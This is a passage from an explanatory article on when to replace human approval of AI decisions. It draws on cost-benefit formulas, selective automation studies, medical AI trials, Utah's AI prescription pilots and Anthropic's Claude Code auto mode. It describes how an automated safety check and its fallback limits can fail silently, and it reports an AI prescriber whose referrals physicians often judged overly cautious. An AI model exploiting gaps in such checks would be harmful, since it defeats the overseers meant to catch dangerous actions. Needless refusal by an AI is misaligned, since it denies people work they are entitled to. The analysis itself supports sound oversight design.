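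The organisation should compare its approvers with each other to decide what to repair. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a freight company whose 150 drivers made 617 mistakes in a year. The company sent the same warning letter after every mistake. The seven drivers who made 12 or more mistakes accounted for only 18% of the total, so even perfect work from them would have left most of the mistakes. Deming attributed about half the mistakes to the system in which the drivers worked. If nearly all of an organisation's approvers have similarly low catch rates, it should change the queue, the evidence or the time allowed instead of telling individuals to be more careful.

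An organization that drops approval shouldn't treat a fall in recorded errors as proof that the decision was right. Deming knew of a company that reduced its recorded defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors, but customers then started returning the products.

If an organisation already has an automated check, *d* is only the share of errors that approvers catch and the check misses, and this share was 0.57% in Anthropic's experiment. At $5 a review and $2,000 an error, adding human approval to the check would be worth its cost only if at least about 44% of the AI's commands were dangerous. The share might be much higher for actions that break an unwritten rule.

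### Reversible errors, delays and repeated errors

The loss *L* should be the amount saved by stopping an error beforehand rather than finding it later. Suppose an error costs $2,000 if nobody notices it and $200 if someone notices and reverses it. If half of the errors are noticed in time, the average loss is $1,100, and the break-even error rate at a 13.6% catch rate rises from 2.2% to 4.0%. If all of them are, it rises to 21%. An organisation that makes decisions easier to reverse can therefore drop approval sooner, provided it also finds the errors.

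Anthropic used a ten-point harm scale that could help an organisation sort its decisions this way. Overwriting a scratch file scores zero because it is fully reversible, deleting rows from a production database scores seven, and leaking a company's entire source code scores ten. A single average loss for everything a coding agent does would be far too high for scratch files and far too low for leaks.

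The formula should also count delay as a cost of approval, because approval delays every case, including the ones the AI got right. If waiting for an approver costs $10 per case on top of the $5 review, the break-even rate rises from 2.2% to 5.9%. Delay can also be useful, for example by giving a customer time to report a stolen card. But a bank can hold payments for an hour without having anyone approve them, so it should count that as a benefit of the hold rather than of approval.

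Even approvers who catch few errors can be worthwhile when the AI repeats the same error. Suppose a flaw in the AI would cause the same error in 500 cases. By the formula, approvers who catch 13.6% of errors would stop 68 of them. But if somebody fixes the flaw after the first catch, the organisation avoids nearly all 500. If each review is an independent chance to catch the error, the first catch comes on average at about the seventh case, and there is a 95% chance of a catch within 20 cases.

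This argument assumes that the approvers don't all overlook the error for the same reason, and that somebody investigates why an approver reversed a decision. It also supports checking some cases more strongly than requiring approval for all of them. A reviewer who checks one case in ten afterwards and catches 60% of the errors would find the flaw after about 17 errors on average. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm those errors would do.

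When errors are extremely rare, even one can be a warning. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) considers a supplier with only three defective parts in the last million. A new batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting a random 760 of them raises that only to 99.9%. Sampling therefore gives little direct protection. But Baudin would treat any defect as strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and would inspect every part until the process recovered.

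### When the number of cases grows

The formula compares costs and benefits per case, so it gives the same answer for a hundred cases as for a million. But total harm depends on the number of cases, which often rises as AI gets cheaper.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI speeds up product development, while better screening halves its error rate. If the agency used to approve 200 harmful products out of 10,000 applications, it now approves 300 out of 30,000, so harm rises by 50% even though its decisions are more accurate.

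Deming's rule could make this worse. Suppose an organisation has the same growth in cases, its approvers catch 13.6% of errors, and it uses the $5 and $2,000 figures without overrides. At an error rate of 2%, a review prevents $5.44 of losses, slightly more than it costs. At 1%, it prevents $2.72, so the organisation drops approval. The number of errors that get through then rises from 173 of 200 to all 300, an increase of nearly three-quarters.

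Keeping approval would be a poor response, because reviews would cost $150,000 and prevent only about $82,000 of losses. But the organisation may still have a limit on how many errors it can tolerate in a year, so it should calculate the expected number of errors by multiplying the year's cases by the error rate after any review. If that number is too high, it needs a better AI, a better check or fewer cases.

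Naito argues that in fields such as medicine and law, the number of serious failures should determine what is tolerable. The example counts the additional harmful approvals but not the additional useful ones. If the agency also approved thousands more effective products, the public might be better off despite the extra harm. A fixed limit makes most sense where the benefits of extra cases are small or go to people other than those harmed.

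Giving reviewers more cases can also lower the share of errors they catch. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who searched less and granted more patents when promotion left them less time for each application. On average, those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if the work keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years.

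### When the loss is hard to estimate

The loss from an error is often the least certain number in the formula. Deming himself wrote in 1971 that "no one can calculate the cost" of a defective item once it reaches the market. In 1975, he added that no one could put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness, and he suspected that Japanese manufacturers would have rejected statistical quality control in 1949 if they had relied on cost-benefit analysis. Baudin accepts the logic of Deming's rule but notes that most of the cost of a defect is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

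An organisation that can't estimate the loss from an error precisely can still calculate how large the loss would have to be for approval to pay. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, approvers catch 13.6% of errors, and the other costs are as before, approval pays only if an average error costs more than about $4,400. Managers who can't say whether an error costs $500 or $1,500 can still agree that it costs less than $4,400. If their estimates run from $1,000 to $50,000, the formula can't show whether approval pays, and they should find out more about the loss before they change the approval rule.

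### Rare catastrophes

The average loss per error can be misleading when a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1,000 of them are wrong. One error in 10,000 costs $5 million and the rest cost $1,500, so the average is about $2,000. A $5 million error happens about once every ten years, so three years of records have a 74% chance of containing none. The organisation would then estimate the average loss at $1,500. Even the correct average would be a poor guide if a single $5 million loss could bankrupt the organisation.

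This is a good reason not to rely on the formula for such errors, but it doesn't justify relying on weak approval. Approvers who catch 13.6% of catastrophic errors would reduce them from one every ten years to one every eleven or twelve. They would have to catch 90% to reduce them to one a century.

For actions that could be ruinous, the organisation should therefore decide how often it could accept a failure and work out the catch rate it needs. If its approvers can't reach that rate, it needs another safeguard, such as a cap on the size of a payment or a backup that the AI can't delete. Deming also accepted that full inspection might be necessary in extreme situations, such as where safety was at risk, according to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.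 That advice is compatible with the low catch rate in its experiment if such changes are few enough for users to examine each one properly.

### Losses that fall on other people

An organisation may count only the losses it pays for. Suppose an error costs $2,000, of which the organisation pays $200 and its customers pay the rest. If approvers catch 60% of errors and the other costs are unchanged, approval breaks even at an error rate of 0.5% when the organisation counts the full loss, but at 5% when it counts only its own share. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the organisation would save money by dropping approval, but its customers would lose more than it saved.

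The remedy is to include everyone's losses in both *L* and *M*, since a wrongful override can hurt a customer too. Complaints won't reveal all of these losses. Naito points out that undetected errors can harm patients or litigants who never deal with the institution that made them. A regulator can also make the organisation pay for the harm, which brings its own losses closer to the total.

Even a total that includes every gain and loss lets one person's gain offset another person's loss. If the organisation thinks it owes each person a minimum level of protection, it should set a maximum error rate for each affected group and use the formula only to choose among arrangements that stay within those limits. A right to a human decision also rules out some arrangements, however much they would save.

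### Accountability has no agreed price

People may also want approval so that someone is accountable for each decision. This benefit could go on the left side of the formula as an amount *A* per case, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

The organisation can calculate how large *A* would have to be to justify approval. With an error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 13.6% and the earlier costs, approval loses $3.27 per case. At 100,000 cases a year, keeping approval for accountability would cost $327,000 a year. Managers can then consider whether accountability is worth that much, and whether a named manager who answers for the whole policy would provide it for less.

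They should also ask whether approval provides any accountability. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over. An approver with two minutes per case and a low catch rate may be in that position. The organisation can blame them for a mistake because they signed off on it, but this does very little for the person harmed. *A* should therefore be close to zero unless the approver has the time, evidence and authority to change the decision.

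## Choose which cases go ahead without approval

Under selective automation, the AI decides the cases where it is reliable and people decide the rest. This can work better than requiring approval for every case or for none, because approvers add little where the AI is nearly always right and may add a lot where it is close to guessing. The organisation has to be able to tell these cases apart in advance.

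### When the AI should decide alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) worked out which cases should go ahead without human approval in an online fact-checking task. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and about 65% were. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% really were true.

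In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But people and GPT-4o did well on different statements. When GPT-4o's probability was 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following it.

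For any probability *x*, the AI's own accuracy is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Under the best policy, the AI decides when its accuracy is higher than that of people who have seen *x*, and people decide otherwise. Here, that meant automating decisions on statements with a probability below 33% or above 69% and sending the others to people.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The last row shows the AI's accuracy alone, for comparison.

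| Who decided | Did people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| People | Only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Yes | 74.9% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |

Selective automation was the most accurate, and it cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its probability contained little useful information.

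Participants did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

The latest version of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, with web access. It assumes that people would respond to the AI's probabilities as they did in 2024. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, or about 34 more errors per thousand statements than Sol alone. Full human approval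 made little difference to accuracy with GPT-4o.

### What fact-checking shows about expert work

An organisation shouldn't copy the 33% and 69% cut-offs. The participants were members of the public who spent under a minute on each statement. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found nearly the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident about their own judgement. The experiment also treated both kinds of error as equally bad, but a bank usually loses more from a missed fraud than from a false alarm, so it should compare expected losses instead of accuracy.

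The participants probably did better than GPT-4o on uncertain statements partly because they could search the web and it couldn't. A bank's analysts would need a comparable advantage, such as being able to phone the customer.

The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that this assumption typically fails when people and the AI draw on the same evidence. For example, a doctor may treat a test result and the AI's recommendation as two separate reasons for a diagnosis when the recommendation already takes the test into account. The method predicted the results of most arrangements well in the fact-checking task, where people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated, but it might do worse at a bank if staff and the AI rely on the same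 evidence.

A bank can still use the same procedure on its own records. It would group past proposals by the AI's score, measure how often the AI and the analysts were right in each group, and consider automating the groups where the AI did better. Like the researchers, it should then test the resulting policy on new cases.

### Test release rules against an error limit

The AI may be better than people on some cases and still not be good enough to act alone. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) starts instead from the highest error rate an organisation will accept among the answers it releases without review.

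In their setup, one AI model writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the first model revises the answer using the verifier's feedback. A release rule consists of a threshold and a maximum number of attempts. With three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and limits of one to ten attempts, there are 30 possible rules. The organisation chooses between them as follows:

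1. Set the error limit, and the acceptable risk of approving a rule that breaks it. Cho and Sun used 5% and 10%.
2. Give each pilot task one of the thresholds at random, and run the AI until an answer passes or it has made ten attempts.
3. Have an expert grade each passing answer as right or wrong. Stop after a number of grades fixed in advance. Keep a record of tasks where nothing passed, because they show how much work a rule would leave to people.
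4. For each rule, take the graded answers that it would have released. Calculate how likely it is that there would be so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%.
5. Approve the rule only if that probability is very small, allowing for the number of rules tested.
6. Use the approved rule that automates the most tasks. If no rule passes, send every task to a person.

One grade can count towards several rules. If an answer passes at a threshold of 0.95 on the third attempt, every rule that uses that threshold and allows at least three attempts would have released the same answer.

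Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as how fast one line of sales grew in the year another line peaked. The AI was right 54% of the time on its first attempt and 89% on its tenth, so releasing every answer would have broken the 5% limit. They repeated the procedure 30 times for each number of grades and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 questions they had set aside. The AI handled an average of 2.5% of those questions with 1,000 grades and 24.2% with 5,000. The error rate among released answers stayed near 1.2%.

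Automation rose with more grades because the procedure approved a rule more often, not because the AI improved. The rule released an answer only if it got a perfect score within ten attempts, which automated 25% of the questions. With 1,000 grades, the procedure approved this rule in 3 of the 30 repetitions and automated nothing in the other 27. With 5,000 grades, it approved the rule in 29 of the 30.

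If grading an answer takes as long as answering the question, the organisation would recover the experts' time only after another 20,000 questions. But the strict rule required only about one in eight of the 5,000 grades, because far more answers passed at the two looser thresholds.

An organisation that chose the strict rule in advance could test only that rule, using about 200 grades. It could approve the rule at 95% confidence if it found no more than four errors. A rule with a true error rate of 1.2% would pass about nine times in ten. A small pilot could suggest which rule to test, as long as the test uses new cases.

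Relying on the verifier alone worked badly. Cho and Sun also tried releasing an answer after three or five high scores in a row, without expert grades. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, this automated 77% to 87% of the questions, but between 5.7% and 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring repeated perfect scores kept errors within the limit but automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

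The study shows that the statistics work, but it is weaker evidence about expert grading because the grades didn't come from practising experts. They came from the benchmark's answers, which the researchers corrected with AI help. The researchers also removed 377 questions whose answers they could not settle, and an organisation can't drop such cases from its own work. The guarantee holds only while the tasks and models stay the same, so the organisation needs to be ready to return to full review if either changes.

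### Why thirty rules need more evidence than one

By the earlier bound, 59 cases without an error are enough to approve a single rule with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the 5% limit.

Suppose an organisation tests 30 rules, each on its own 59 cases, and every rule is wrong 5% of the time. Each rule has a 4.8% chance of making no errors in its test, so the chance that at least one rule makes none is about 77%. The organisation would pick that rule because it looked best, although it had only been lucky. If the rules are tested on the same cases, their results tend to be similar, which reduces the 77%, but the risk can still be well above 5%.

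The simplest correction is to divide the allowed risk equally among the rules. With 30 rules and a total risk of 5%, each rule gets 0.17%, and 125 cases without an error are enough to approve a rule.

| Rules tested | Cases needed per rule with no errors | Cases needed per rule with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 93 |
| 5 | 90 | 130 |
| 30 | 125 | 170 |
| 100 | 149 | 196 |

By this measure, testing 100 rules instead of one multiplies the requirement by only about 2.5. Cho and Sun use a more efficient correction. They give a larger share of the allowed risk to the rules with ten attempts, which automate the most at each threshold, and relax the test for the remaining rules each time one passes.

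The same problem arises when someone adjusts a threshold on past cases until the error rate falls below 5%. Each threshold they try counts as another rule, even if they never write it down. They should either correct for every threshold they tried or choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

A safe rule can also fail the test. On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the strict rule was wrong only about 1.5% of the time, but with a 5% limit it passed in none of the 30 repetitions, even with 800 grades. With a 10% limit, it passed in 22. An organisation in this position should keep requiring approval while it collects more grades, but it may not need a better AI.

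### One radiologist or two

An organisation can also use an AI's score to decide how much human review a case gets. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to one in which the AI system Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher.

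*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection rates and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, over a follow-up of up to two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
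| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. That group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It is therefore stronger evidence that reducing readings did no serious harm than that the AI prevented later cancers.

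The trial can't show that sorting the scans improved detection, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. The 44% figure may also overstate the time saved. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. A reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and many radiologists spend much of their day on other work.

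A radiologist still read every scan in the trial. Some researchers want to go further and leave the lowest-risk scans unread, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give figures from the trial's first 80,000 women that show why this is tempting:

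| AI score | Scans | Cancers detected | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving the scans scored 1 to 7 unread would have spared radiologists from reading 76% of the scans and missed six (2.5%) of the cancers they detected. But the table includes only cancers that a radiologist found, so it doesn't show how many others those scans contained. Radiologists also had information besides the image. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of those called back for further tests had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A hospital that wanted to leave scans unread could ask about symptoms first and have a radiologist read the scans of anyone who reports one.

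A release rule also needs a default for cases the AI can't score. Transpara gave no score for 306 scans, and under the trial's protocol, such scans went to standard reading. If the AI returns an error or a document is missing, a bank should likewise send the alert to an analyst.

A cut-off that suits one version of an AI may not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI on the same kind of screening. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a score of 9 from the newer version doesn't mean the same as a 9 from the older one.

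### Confident errors

Selective automation fails if the AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found this problem on a set of questions that included science, long documents and spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from members of the public was right 49.9% of the time. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

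People could have helped more than that. On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and people were right, so a perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. But the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions. On the deception tasks, that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On the questions the AI was least sure about, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at the questions the AI had got wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, people beat the AI on its uncertain cases. Experts might also beat the AI on the questions it was unsure about here, but an organisation needs to check that before it sends them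 the AI's doubtful cases.

Adjusting the AI's confidence scores doesn't show which of its decisions are wrong. If the AI is right on 95% of the cases it scores at 99%, the organisation can relabel them as 95%, but it needs other information to pick out the errors. For example, a bank might send an alert to an analyst, whatever the AI's score, whenever the payment is large, the recipient is new or the customer has recently reported a problem.

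### Weak groups hidden by the average

A release rule can stay within its error limit overall but exceed it for some groups of people. Suppose a bank's AI closes 10,000 alerts without approval and 120 of the closures are wrong, an error rate of 1.2%. If 500 of the alerts concern customers who have recently moved abroad, and 50 of those closures are wrong, that group's error rate is 10%, compared with about 0.7% for everyone else.

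AI-supported screening in the Swedish trial also performed worse for one group, detecting 71.1% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts compared with 80.5% overall (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Standard reading detected 60% in that group, so AI-supported screening was still the better choice for these women. But a hospital that planned to leave some scans unread should test that rule separately on women with dense breasts. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether accuracy differed between ethnic groups.

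Testing groups separately takes more cases. If the bank divides its customers into four groups and won't use a rule until all four pass, it needs 59 error-free cases from each to support a 5% error limit at 95% confidence. If it wants to release each group's alerts as soon as that group passes, it must divide the allowed risk of wrongly passing a group among four separate decisions. Dividing it equally raises the requirement to 86 error-free cases per group. If a group is too small to supply enough cases, the bank should keep requiring approval for its alerts.

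### When people get only the hard cases

Selective automation leaves approvers with the harder cases. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 alerts, and the bank lets it decide 700 of them without approval, with an error rate of 1.2% on those. About 8 errors go through, and the other 42 are among the 300 alerts left for analysts. The AI is now wrong on 14% of the alerts they see, up from 5%. Analysts may catch a larger share of the errors because errors are more common, or a smaller share because the cases are harder, so the bank has to measure that share again.

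It also shouldn't cut staff in proportion to the drop in alerts that people have to check. If the AI handled 70% of the day's 1,000 alerts, 300 would remain. The team of five described earlier can check 240 a day at ten minutes each, so it would still fall 60 short.

Managers may also think analysts are performing worse when the cases left to them are harder. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right on about 64% of the statements left to them under selective automation, compared with 69% when they judged every statement without the AI's help. A bank should compare analysts with each other on similar cases, not with their own results from before the change.

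New analysts also need ordinary cases to learn what harmless activity looks like. The bank can give them a random sample of the alerts that the AI would have closed, mixed in with their other cases and without the AI's answer. This uses some of the time that automation saved, but it also gives the bank a check on the cases it no longer reviews.

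## Loosen approval in stages and restore it when errors rise

Once an organisation has chosen which cases can proceed without human approval, it has to decide how much evidence to collect before it stops approving them, and what would make it start again. This has been done in at least four ways: making the AI pass a trial first, relaxing review after a set number of cases, replacing the approver with an automated check, and following a sampling plan that loosens and tightens review under set rules.

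### Passing a trial first

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Its makers had to show that it met targets fixed in advance. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none of whom had a history of the disease, and compared IDx-DR's results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the outcome:

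| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | Over 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | Over 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI in any medical specialty to give a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the image.

Setting the target first prevents a maker from choosing one that fits the results, but the target still has to suit the job. IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients who had the disease, and the confidence interval allows for a true detection rate slightly below 85%. At the trial's disease rate of 23.8%, about 4% of the patients it cleared would have had the disease.

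Those figures are easier to accept because many patients would otherwise have had no examination. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes missed examinations to a shortage of eye specialists, patients who don't attend and doctors who don't refer them. Medical societies also recommend an examination every year, so a later one may find what an earlier one missed. A bank that already has analysts reading every alert couldn't justify a 13% miss rate in the same way.

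IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The maker also accepts liability by contract, which is unusual. Competitors have since run their own trials. EyeArt obtained FDA clearance in 2020, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

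In 2023, the maker of IDx-DR tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker ran a new study at eight clinics and registered the protocol publicly. Other organisations should do the same when their AI's input changes, because such a change can matter as much as a change to the AI itself.

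A trial can't show whether the AI is still accurate three years later. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician from autonomous eye screening also removes any continual feedback. The feedback that remains is subject to the verification bias described earlier, because a specialist will probably discover a false alarm when the patient arrives for an appointment, but nobody examines the patients whom the AI cleared.

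### Counting cases in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its rules, and relaxes human review as cases accumulate. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its app can issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
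2. Up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To reach the next stage, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

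If physicians found no errors in 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. If they found none in 500, it would be about 0.6%. But the pilot needs only 95% agreement to move on, which allows five disagreements in 100 cases or 25 in 500. If each disagreement is an error by the AI, the upper bounds are much higher.

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with errors in 5% of cases |
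|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 7% |

The bar on serious adverse events is stricter, but seeing none in 100 patients shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. A four-week stage could also miss a side effect that takes two months to appear. These weaknesses are tolerable for acne treatment, where most errors should do little harm, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200 if the AI prescribed it wrongly.

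Utah's earlier pilot, which lets an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 non-controlled drugs, uses larger numbers. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5 to 10% each month. If physicians found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.24% after all 1,250. The agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

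The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

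Doctronic would fail a 95% agreement test on the first figure and pass it on the second. The second figure is biased upward because only the disputed cases got another opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician who read the undisputed renewals might have rejected some of them. An organisation that sets an agreement target should therefore specify, before the pilot starts, who will review which cases.

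It should also find out how often its experts agree with each other. If two physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even an excellent AI is unlikely to reach 95% agreement with either of them. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sensibly expects companies to publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, beside a measured rate of disagreement between people. The State of Utah reported in early slides that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other.

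The AI also referred 28% of cases to a physician instead of renewing the prescription, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might improve the system, but it would change the release rule, so the earlier agreement figures would no longer describe the system in use. The count of 250 patients should then start again.

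In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't cover the later ones. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

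Continuous review is better only if the reviewers catch errors. A more serious weakness of Utah's approach is that the state can use a count to decide when to loosen review, but not when to tighten it. The state receives monthly reports from Doctronic and can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but somebody has to notice a problem in the reports and decide to act.

Even the number of renewals reviewed in the second stage is unclear. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. If reviewers found no errors, the full review would show that the error rate was below about 0.3%, while a sample of 100 would show only that it was below 3%.

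### Replacing the approver with an automated check

By contrast, Anthropic replaced most human approvals in Claude Code all at once. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to examine the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too.

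Its main evidence was the experiment with paid testers described earlier, which compared the check with the kind of approver it would replace. This is more useful than comparing the check with a perfect approver.

Claude Code also automatically returns to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Suppose the check blocked one harmless action in 100 at random. The chance that it would block any particular three in a row is one in a million, so three consecutive blocks nearly always mean that the agent keeps trying something the check considers dangerous. The limit of 20 detects problems that build up more slowly, but at the same rate of false alarms, a session of about 2,000 harmless actions would also reach it.

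Neither limit responds to dangerous actions that the check allows. If a faulty update caused the check to approve everything, Claude Code would never reach either limit and so would never return to manual approval. An organisation that relies on an automated check needs a separate way to find the dangerous actions it misses, such as running known dangerous commands through the check after every update.

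The fallback may make better use of human approvers than ordinary prompts do, because the user sees fewer requests and a larger share of them deserve attention. But the user has to be there to respond. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If that agent had needed approval at midnight, it would presumably have had to wait until morning.

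Vorwerck also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every action by hand when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, as Anthropic advises. Engineers at Nuro and the healthcare company Garner Health also keep control of messages and code reviews that go to other people. These exceptions make sense because a bad change to a live system or an embarrassing email may be hard to undo.

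Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so this safeguard depends on neither the user's attention nor a judgement about the particular case. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A fixed ban like this is useful where a single error would do serious harm and legitimate exceptions are rare.

### A rule that tightens as well as loosens

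Factories have had a rule for moving between full and partial inspection since 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a sampling plan for continuous production. Applied to an AI's decisions, it works as follows:

1. Review every case until *i* cases in a row are correct.
2. Then review a random fraction *f* of cases.
3. At the first error, go back to reviewing every case.

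An organisation can use the plan without knowing the AI's error rate. Review loosens only after a long run of correct cases, so most cases go ahead without approval if errors are rare, but every case is reviewed most of the time if errors are common.

The share of cases reviewed in the long run depends on the AI's error rate, *p*. If errors are independent and reviewers catch all of them, the plan is in its sampling stage whenever the last *i* reviewed cases were all correct, which has probability *R* = (1 − *p*)^*i*.

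Out of every 100 reviewed cases, an average of 100*R* therefore come from the sampling stage and 100(1 − *R*) from full review. Each case reviewed during sampling stands for 1/*f* cases in total, because the others went ahead alone. So for each reviewed case, the total number of cases is

(1 − *R*) + *R*/*f*

The share reviewed is one divided by this total. Multiplying the top and bottom by *f* gives

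share reviewed = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)
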